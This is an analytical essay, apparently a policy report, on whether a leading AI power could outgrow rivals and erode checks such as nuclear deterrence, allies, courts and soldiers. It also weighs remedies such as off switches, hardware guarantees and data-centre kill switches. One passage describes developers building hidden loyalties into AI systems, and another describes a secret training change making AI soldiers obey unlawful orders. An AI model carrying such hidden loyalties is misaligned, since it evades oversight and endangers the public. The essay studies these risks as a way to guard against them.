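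Davidson can imagine two situations in which a leader might make the effort anyway. In one, a small group seizes power in the United States and uses obedient AI to run the government and much of the economy. In the other, the United States and its allies jointly keep the technology from authoritarian countries, as they have begun to do with chips. A bloc led by China could do the same.

The last objection is that forming a dominant bloc sets a precedent for splitting it. If 51 of 100 equal parties can form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. Members of the first bloc might foresee this and refuse to form it. Davidson doubts that this fear would stop them, because a shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together, and a single country's government could prevent part of its own economy from breaking away.

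He tentatively concludes that the leading AI country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country will make that effort. He also leaves out military responses, such as sabotage by rivals, so his argument covers only what is economically possible.

A country that outgrew the rest of the world could still lose its dominance, because it would eventually reach the limits of technology and stop growing, and others could then catch up. Davidson suggests it could avoid this by claiming resources in space while it was ahead. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 percent of world output took 90 percent of the solar system's energy, it would turn a temporary lead in technology into lasting ownership. It is much less clear whether a country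 with only 60 percent of world output could take nearly everything.

A company might also become the dominant power. Davidson estimates that the world has about $400 trillion of productive physical capital. A company that began with $1 trillion of machines and doubled them every month would have $512 trillion after nine months. He first thought this unlikely because he expected the first doublings after AGI to take about a year each, but he later came to see it as more plausible. A government would have strong reasons to stop such a company long before then.

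### RAND's model of a self-reinforcing lead

*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) uses a model to examine when a leader's gains would outpace copying by a follower. Each could be a country or a bloc. The model tracks the gaps between them in how good their AI is, how widely their economies use it, and how much hardware they have to run it.

Each gap can widen the others. Better AI is useful in more jobs, so more firms adopt it. Wider use produces data and experience that improve the AI, and income that pays for more chips and data centres. But copying and the follower's own investment tend to close the gaps. The leader has a decisive economic advantage if the widening forces are stronger and no policy available to the follower can restore the balance.

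In the simplest version, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. Suppose the gaps in technology and use would each close at a rate of 0.2 a year if nothing else affected them, but the gap in one also affects the gap in the other. The gaps shrink if the product of these two cross-effects is less than the product of the two closing rates, which is 0.04, and widen if it is more. If each cross-effect is 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up. If each is 0.3, their product is 0.09 and the gaps eventually grow by about 10 percent a year, even though the follower keeps copying the leader.

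If better AI speeds up its own improvement enough to outweigh the follower's copying of the leader, the technology gap grows by itself and widens the other gaps. A hardware shortage can slow the leader at first. But if the leader spends enough of its extra income on hardware, the shortage eventually holds back the follower instead.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the strengths of most of these effects at random from wide ranges. The leader started between 3 and 24 months ahead. The table gives the results for the shortest and longest head starts, as percentages of runs.

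| Head start | Investment responds | Gaps tend to close | Gaps widen, but less than 100-fold by year 20 | Leader reaches 100 times the follower's income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Quickly | 20.4 | 33.8 | 45.8 |
| 3 months | Slowly | 23.6 | 37.6 | 38.8 |
| 24 months | Quickly | 21.6 | 16.4 | 62.0 |
| 24 months | Slowly | 20.2 | 21.4 | 58.4 |

A longer head start barely affects whether the gaps close, but if they don't close, it makes an extreme outcome more likely. In the middle group, the leader was on average only about 30 percent richer than the follower after 20 years, so a lead in the model can reinforce itself and still be modest for decades.

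These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma let the effect of the technology gap on its own growth range from −0.30 to 0.50, so the effect was positive, making the gap self-reinforcing, in about five-eighths of the draws. The upper limit depends on several guesses, including that a quarter of the leader's gain in research speed would be unavailable to the follower. If that share were only a tenth, the same calculation would give a limit of about 0.2.

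Technology was self-reinforcing in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached the 100-fold gap. One would expect roughly 1,500 runs to lack this effect, and only 82 runs without it reached the gap. The chance of extreme dominance in the model thus depends mostly on whether better AI helps its owner improve AI faster than others can copy the results.

Sytsma then tested whether the follower could still change the outcome once the leader was five times richer. The stronger of two policies, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's chips, supply chains and construction of new infrastructure. When technology was self-reinforcing, even the strongest version of this policy prevented a 100-fold gap in only 11.5 percent of cases. When technology was not self-reinforcing, the strongest version prevented the gap in 92.8 percent of cases and a medium version in 67.5 percent, though these figures come from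 only about 80 runs. A milder policy of limiting the leader's sales to other countries prevented the gap in at most 0.8 percent of the self-reinforcing cases and 19.3 percent of the rest. When the follower acted earlier, strong denial prevented the gap in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing cases.

A follower can deny the leader supplies only if it has power over them. The policies in the simulation look more like what the United States, the current leader, is doing to China. If the United States began to widen its lead over every other country, the countries best placed to stop it would be partners such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, which depend on it for protection.

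Sytsma's most important assumption is that AGI can fully replace human labour, so a shortage of workers never holds back growth. Sytsma drops this assumption in an appendix and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, though its timing could change. The model also assumes that AI is reliable and stays under control, that the strength of each effect stays constant, and that nobody forms new alliances in response. In the model, copying doesn't get easier as the gap grows, although a follower far behind has more to copy. Sytsma notes that if copying did get easier, divergence would be less common, and an endlessly widening gap could turn into a very large but limited one.

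The results therefore describe conditions and are not a forecast. Sytsma also says that a decisive economic advantage need not last forever or give the leader the power to coerce others. A country with a hundredth of the leader's income might still have nuclear weapons.

### Whether AI will spread like earlier technologies

Sceptics expect AI to transform economies but eventually spread to everyone, as electricity and computers did. Rivals invest, imitate and reorganise, so the main uncertainty is how long they take to catch up. Gilpin used the same process to explain why hegemons decline.

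The evidence from 2026 mostly supports them. Open-weight models were only months behind the best closed ones, and a rival could start using them without its own data centre and large engineering staff. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. If one Chinese company fails or loses its supply of chips, others can carry on. Segal reports that middle powers also hope that using AI well will matter as much as inventing it.

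But AI, unlike electric motors, already helps build its successors, so its history may be a poor guide to what happens when it does most of the work. Anthropic argues that developers need compute to run experiments, that these lead to better methods, and that this cycle will tighten as AI does more of the research. Segal thinks that self-improving AI could leave middle powers permanently unable to catch up. Neither claim shows that the leader could keep its discoveries secret, as both Davidson's argument and the self-reinforcing runs in Sytsma's model require.

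Technology could also spread to China without spreading much further. Anthropic says that Chinese developers seem to be moving away from releasing their best models openly. If they do, the United States and China could remain close in capability while both move further ahead of other countries. This would not be AI unipolarity, but a country such as Kenya would have only two suppliers to choose between and little hope of becoming a supplier itself.

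### Signs that would tell the two futures apart

| Sign | Recent position | Change that would suggest lasting dominance |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of the best Chinese models | 7 months on average since 2023 | A lag well beyond 14 months, the longest since 2023 |
| Lag of the best open-weight models | 4 months in early 2026 | A growing lag, or no more open releases near the frontier |
| China's share of AI compute | 11 to 15 percent | A falling share despite heavy investment |
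| American share of world output | About 25 percent | A rise towards half |
| American limits on AI exports | Strictest for China | Lasting bans that cover allies too |

No single row would be enough to show that a lead was becoming permanent. A longer Chinese lag might only mean that one company had a bad year, and a larger American share of output might come from data centres that other countries were about to match. Several changes together would be more worrying, especially if American companies were also giving up profitable foreign sales, since Davidson thinks a leader would have to give up such sales to stop its technology from spreading.

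The speed of change also matters. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* argues that an actor becomes a hegemon if its power becomes self-sustaining before the actors it threatens can recognise the danger and organise against it. It suggests watching companies' revenue growth and countries' shares of compute. Rough figures for both are public, but revenue can also rise because a company raises its prices.

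The most useful sign, though harder to observe, is how much each new model speeds up AI research. Developers could measure this by giving two research teams the same compute, one with the newest model and one with its predecessor, and comparing how fast they improve AI. If the newer model's advantage grew with each generation and rivals did not get it soon afterwards, technology would be reinforcing itself in the way that produced most of the extreme outcomes in Sytsma's model. But companies have commercial reasons to keep the results private, and their governments also have reason to keep them private if they hope to stay ahead.

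A rival that waits for clear proof that a lead will last may act too late, but if it acts on an early, ambiguous sign, it could start a conflict over a lead that would have disappeared within a year.

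## The checks on past hegemons and what AI does to them

Even a state whose economy outgrew all others would face rivals with nuclear weapons, allies whose help it needed, and soldiers who might refuse its orders. Similar checks constrained past hegemons, and enough of them must survive for other countries to be able to correct the mistakes of a state that leads in AI.

| Check | A past case | How AI could weaken it |
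|---|---|---|
| Balancing and nuclear deterrence | The United States did not send troops to help Hungary in 1956 | The leader could find hidden weapons or stop missiles |
| Allies | Turkey kept American troops from invading Iraq through its territory in 2003 | The leader might need fewer foreign bases and suppliers |
| The state's own people | Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament in 1991 | Machines could replace soldiers, officials and taxpayers |
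| Elections, courts and legislatures | American voters gave Congress to the opposition in 2006, during the Iraq war | Events could move too fast for them |
| The rising cost of rule | War taxes made Dutch goods less competitive in the seventeenth century | Force and surveillance could become cheap |
| Others' ability to leave | France left NATO's military command in 1966 | Other countries might have nothing as good to switch to |

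Nuclear deterrence would probably fail only if AI advanced extremely fast, and governments would stop needing taxpayers only if AI replaced most workers. Allies and courts already have less influence over the United States than they seemed to have a few years ago, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI.

### Balancing and nuclear deterrence

Weaker states can balance against a hegemon, and nuclear weapons let even a much poorer state protect what it cares about most. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, who wrote about AI and deterrence in Foreign Affairs in 2025, gave two examples in a later interview with 80,000 Hours. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has little leverage over matters that Russia considers vital, because Russia can threaten to escalate. The United States and South Korea together have about a thousand times North Korea's economic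 power but can't coerce it on such matters.

This protection depends on a second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still devastate the attacker. A state leading in AI could remove a rival's second-strike capability by destroying all of its weapons at once, cutting the links its government uses to order a launch, or shooting down whatever it fires.

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Seawater blocks radar, the oceans are noisy, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites. But an attacker would have to find every submarine at once, because a single one can carry up to 200 warheads. The defender could also confuse the search by playing recordings of submarines through underwater speakers.

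Russia and China also keep missiles on trucks, which are probably easier for AI to find. The United States already collects more satellite images than its analysts can study, and AI is good at recognising patterns in large sets of images. Russia and China can respond with netting, decoys and faster trucks, none of which requires advanced AI.

A missile defence system might have to track hundreds of missiles travelling at 20 times the speed of sound and destroy them in under 30 minutes. It would also have to tell warheads from decoys, which cost much less than interceptors. Winter-Levy said the United States was discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

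Cyberattacks on command networks are a more plausible threat, but governments have prepared for the loss of their commanders. Some bunkers are 700 metres underground, and British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order retaliation if Britain has been destroyed. An attacker also could not rehearse on the real networks, because a test might look like the start of a war.

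Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, answers that these attacks have been infeasible more because of cost than physics. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender will run out of money first. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware tenfold, but only for the leader, and describes a future in which interceptors cost $100,000.

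The numbers are not quite consistent. A tenfold cut would bring a $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut. Even a tenfold cut looks ambitious given Pimpale's own evidence, the accounts of two rocket companies. If AI did all their research and administration for nothing, their costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. The rest of the savings would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale gives some reason to expect savings there too, since a satellite navigation device can cost over $100,000 although its components may cost only a few thousand.

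Pimpale's case is stronger on surveillance. In some conditions, radar satellites can detect the wake of a moving submarine, and lasers can detect even a stationary one within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather. The radar satellites could also look for missile trucks. But a large fleet of satellites and underwater drones would take years to build, and rivals would notice before it was finished.

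If better AI software suddenly let the United States extract much more from the intelligence it already collects, Russia and China might not see the improvement, and so might not know that they needed to hide their weapons better. Winter-Levy and Lalwani therefore treat very fast AI progress as the main exception to their argument. Even then, a president would have to risk American cities on a system that nobody had tested in a real attack. The United States did not use its early nuclear monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union.

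Deterrence could survive and still become more dangerous. A government that fears for its arsenal may build more warheads or let junior officers launch them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and notes that the Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system for this purpose. It also says that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so rivals are likely to disagree about who is ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that this kind of nuclear instability is a strong reason not to race at all.

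Deterrence also protects only states that have nuclear weapons and the allies they are willing to fight for. It might keep an AI leader from conquering China, but it would not help a country like Kenya if the leader cut off its access to AI or dictated its trade policy.

### Allies and the chip supply chain

Past hegemons needed their allies' territory. During the Cold War, the American navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines partly because the submarines had to pass between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, which were all NATO territory. AI might increase this dependence, because a network of undersea sensors needs friendly coasts. It might also reduce the dependence, if long-range drones can do the work of forces that now need a base nearby.

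Allies have a stronger hold on the chip supply chain, because no competitor can match ASML's machines or TSMC's production of advanced chips. In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, Tom Davidson told Gultasli that he thought the Netherlands was largely failing to use this leverage, and that European governments might eventually ask why they should support the production of chips for AI they aren't allowed to use.

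But withholding chips or machines would work slowly. Data centres would keep running on the chips they already had, and chip factories could keep using their existing machines until these needed parts or repairs. Davidson worries most about AI improving AI through better algorithms, which would need no new hardware. He thinks this might compress ten years of progress into one, and gives roughly even odds that no bottleneck would prevent it. Allies who cut off supplies only after this began would probably be too late.

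The allies, in turn, depend on the United States. Taiwan relies on American weapons and protection, and ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California. Allies are therefore in a better position to bargain over terms now than to stop a leader that is already far ahead. So far they have bargained little, and the European Union joined Pax Silica without the guarantee of access it wanted.

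### Soldiers, officials and taxpayers

Rulers need other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, senior Soviet officials attempted a coup and sent tanks into Moscow, but the special forces they were counting on refused to attack the parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. Officials can also tell the public what their government is hiding. In 1971, Daniel Ellsberg, a military analyst, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history showing that several American administrations had misled the public about Vietnam.

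Anthropic argues that dependence on human enforcers has always limited authoritarian rule, and that powerful AI may remove this limit. Anthropic makes this argument about China, but it applies to any state. An American president who orders illegal surveillance also depends on officials, who can question, delay or refuse the order. Davidson points out that a government could design AI systems to obey completely.

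In a 2025 report, Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar described three ways AI could enable a coup. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal to him personally, a developer could build hidden loyalties into systems that others use, or a small group could keep the most powerful AI for itself. A coup in the leading state would concern every other country, because the new ruler would take over that state's lead in AI. Countries that had accepted American leadership because the United States was a democracy would lose their reason for doing so.

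Full replacement is still an extreme assumption. The American military says that humans made the final decisions when it used AI tools in the war with Iran, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But the check can weaken long before machines replace everyone. If drones let 1,000 operators do what once took 50,000 soldiers, a leader needs only 1,000 people willing to follow an unlawful order, and can choose them carefully.

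Governments also need workers to tax. According to an argument known as the "intelligence curse", AI could reduce that need, as oil revenue does. An oil state can neglect schools and courts because its income doesn't depend on productive citizens. Similarly, if AI did nearly all the work, a government could fund itself by taxing a few AI companies and would have less reason to keep its people educated or content.

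Oil states have not all turned out alike. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, and a single autocrat ruled each for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog think rulers share oil money when they fear a revolt. If they are right, it is worrying that AI surveillance and armed drones might make revolts hopeless, because rulers would then have less reason to share. Norway did better than either country, but it was a well-run democracy before it found oil.

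A hegemon that did not need its people's labour would also find it easier to continue a war they opposed, though they could still vote against it. The need for labour stops being a check only if AI replaces most human work. Tax records should give some early warning of that, with corporate taxes rising steeply as income taxes fall. Corporate taxes supplied 11.5 percent of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022.

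### Elections, courts and legislatures

American voters took more than three years to turn against the Iraq war. Amodei warns that AI can go from an amusing toy to something like a nation of geniuses in the several years that Congress may need to pass a law. Davidson estimates that political crises might eventually unfold ten times faster than they used to. A government that takes a day to reach a decision would then be as slow, relative to events, as one that takes ten days now.

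One response would be to let a single leader decide quickly, which Davidson considers extremely dangerous. He would rather use AI to speed up democracy, for instance by having governments explain their needs to AI systems that then negotiate a draft agreement within a day. This could help small countries form a coalition before a stronger one overpowers them one by one. It would be less helpful if the country the coalition was trying to limit supplied all the negotiating systems.

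American courts faced an early test in 2026, after the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which shut the company out of defence work. The Pentagon had wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic.

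Anthropic went to two courts on 9 March, and a judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 27 March, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a parallel designation. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes the court's concern about managing how the military obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict".

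The courts still disagreed months later. In August the San Francisco judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reported that the Washington court upheld the parallel designation on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority thought that Claude's restrictions and the contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge thought the law did not treat a contractor as a supply chain risk for openly enforcing its restrictions.

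Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider. Morse (2026) thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The judges were willing to rule against the government, and 18 days is fast for a court. But the Pentagon had found another supplier within hours. The case also shows how little domestic law protects foreigners. The courts were deciding how the government may treat an American company, and Anthropic's limit on surveillance covered only Americans. A foreign country worried about autonomous weapons had no part in the case.

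The government's supporters have a serious argument too. Todd Blanche, speaking for the Justice Department, said that control of military operations belongs to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier keeping control over lawful military uses of its technology. Voters did not choose Anthropic's executives, and another company might set much worse limits. A law that applied the same limits to every supplier would answer this objection and prevent the Pentagon from switching to a more willing company.

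### The cost of ruling and the ability to leave

Gilpin expected the cost of dominance to rise until a hegemon could no longer afford it. Resistance is one reason the cost rises. Winter-Levy notes that the United States had far better technology than its enemies in Vietnam and Afghanistan and lost both wars. It needed soldiers to control hostile populations, and many of those soldiers died, which helped turn Americans against the wars. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could make an occupation easier to sustain by reducing the number of soldiers it needs.

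The weaker side can use cheap weapons as well. In 2025, Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked its airfields. The war with Iran suggests that AI has not yet made coercion easy. American forces used advanced AI tools, but on 20 September, months into the war, the speaker of Iran's parliament still said the Strait of Hormuz would stay shut until his government's conditions were met. This check may weaken as autonomous weapons improve, but the evidence so far is mixed.

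Countries can also limit a hegemon by leaving its system, as some have begun to do with the dollar. Ordinary businesses can leave an American AI company fairly easily while good open-weight models are available, but it is harder for an army. Davidson argues that no military will want to rely on a model half as intelligent as its rival's, and that China is the only country besides the United States able to build competitive systems at scale. He suggests that if Washington refuses to share its best AI, European governments may need to consider turning to Beijing.

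That threat could improve Europe's bargaining position even if no country carried it out. But a country that did would swap dependence on one great power for dependence on another, and Japan or Taiwan could hardly make the threat believable. The ability to leave is therefore weakening first in defence, where a small difference in quality may matter most.

### What could replace the lost checks

Amodei proposes that a court or a legal review panel have an "off switch" for autonomous weapons. He also suggests training the weapons to seek out and obey legitimate oversight instead of blindly following orders. He would ban their use against Americans entirely, but thinks they may be necessary against foreign enemies. Foreigners would therefore depend on the switch much more than Americans, and they could not ask an American court to use it.

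The switch could be designed to leave the weapons working until a court turns them off. A president would then benefit from every delay, and the appeals court's reluctance to interfere during the war with Iran suggests that delays would be common. If the weapons instead stopped working unless the panel renewed its approval every week, delay would work against the president. Military planners would object that an enemy could disarm the country by attacking the panel. Placing the judges in different locations and letting any few of them renew the approval would reduce this danger.

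Even so, a court can't physically stop a government that ignores it. The president's engineers might remove the switch, so the panel would need its own technicians, access to the weapons, and some officers who would refuse to use altered ones. The off switch would become less reliable as machines replaced people in the military.

If AI systems replace soldiers and officials, they could still provide part of the same check on leaders by refusing unlawful orders. Davidson thinks such refusals are essential if governments use AI in place of civil servants. They might be more dependable than human refusals, because an AI has no family to threaten and no career to lose. But human soldiers decide separately, so a leader has to persuade or frighten many of them. Copies of one model will tend to make the same decision, and a single secret change in training could make a whole army obey orders it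 would otherwise refuse.

Outside inspectors would therefore have to test the models and check that the military was using the versions they had tested. The developer could not enforce the rule alone, because the military could switch to another supplier, as the Pentagon quickly did when it replaced Anthropic. Congress could require every military supplier to build in the same refusals, and courts could enforce that law for as long as the government obeyed them. Foreign countries would still be at risk, because "unlawful" would normally mean unlawful under American law, so the models might still assist an invasion that Congress had approved.

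Other countries would need commitments made directly to them. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using features of AI hardware to assure other states that a country's AI development will not threaten their sovereignty or undermine their nuclear deterrents. A check built into a chip could be harder to break than a promise, especially if several countries helped make and inspect it.

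Such a promise is hard to turn into something a chip can check. A limit on the size of a training run is fairly concrete. But a model that finds farm vehicles in satellite images can probably learn to find missile trucks too, and the hardware may not be able to distinguish the two uses. Visible equipment is easier to limit. Pimpale suggests a treaty that would cap satellites, missile interceptors or the compute used for military research, but notes that a leader has no incentive to sign if only its rival would gain. Nuclear-armed rivals could enforce such a treaty by threatening to expand their arsenals, as long as they could still afford to.

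The most drastic proposal is to give allies kill switches for American data centres, which Davidson defends as a way to keep the peace. If the United States knew that its allies could shut down the data centres when it broke an agreement to share AI, it would have little reason to break the agreement, and the allies would not have to fear being cut off. The switches would let allies enforce the agreement without relying on American judges or officials.

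The kill switches would work only if the United States could not remove them or build other data centres in secret. American leaders would worry about blackmail, or about an ally shutting down hospitals and banks by mistake. They would probably accept the switches only in return for something they could not get elsewhere, such as ASML's machines. The allies would have to get the switches installed while the United States still needed those machines, because afterwards they would have nothing comparable to offer.
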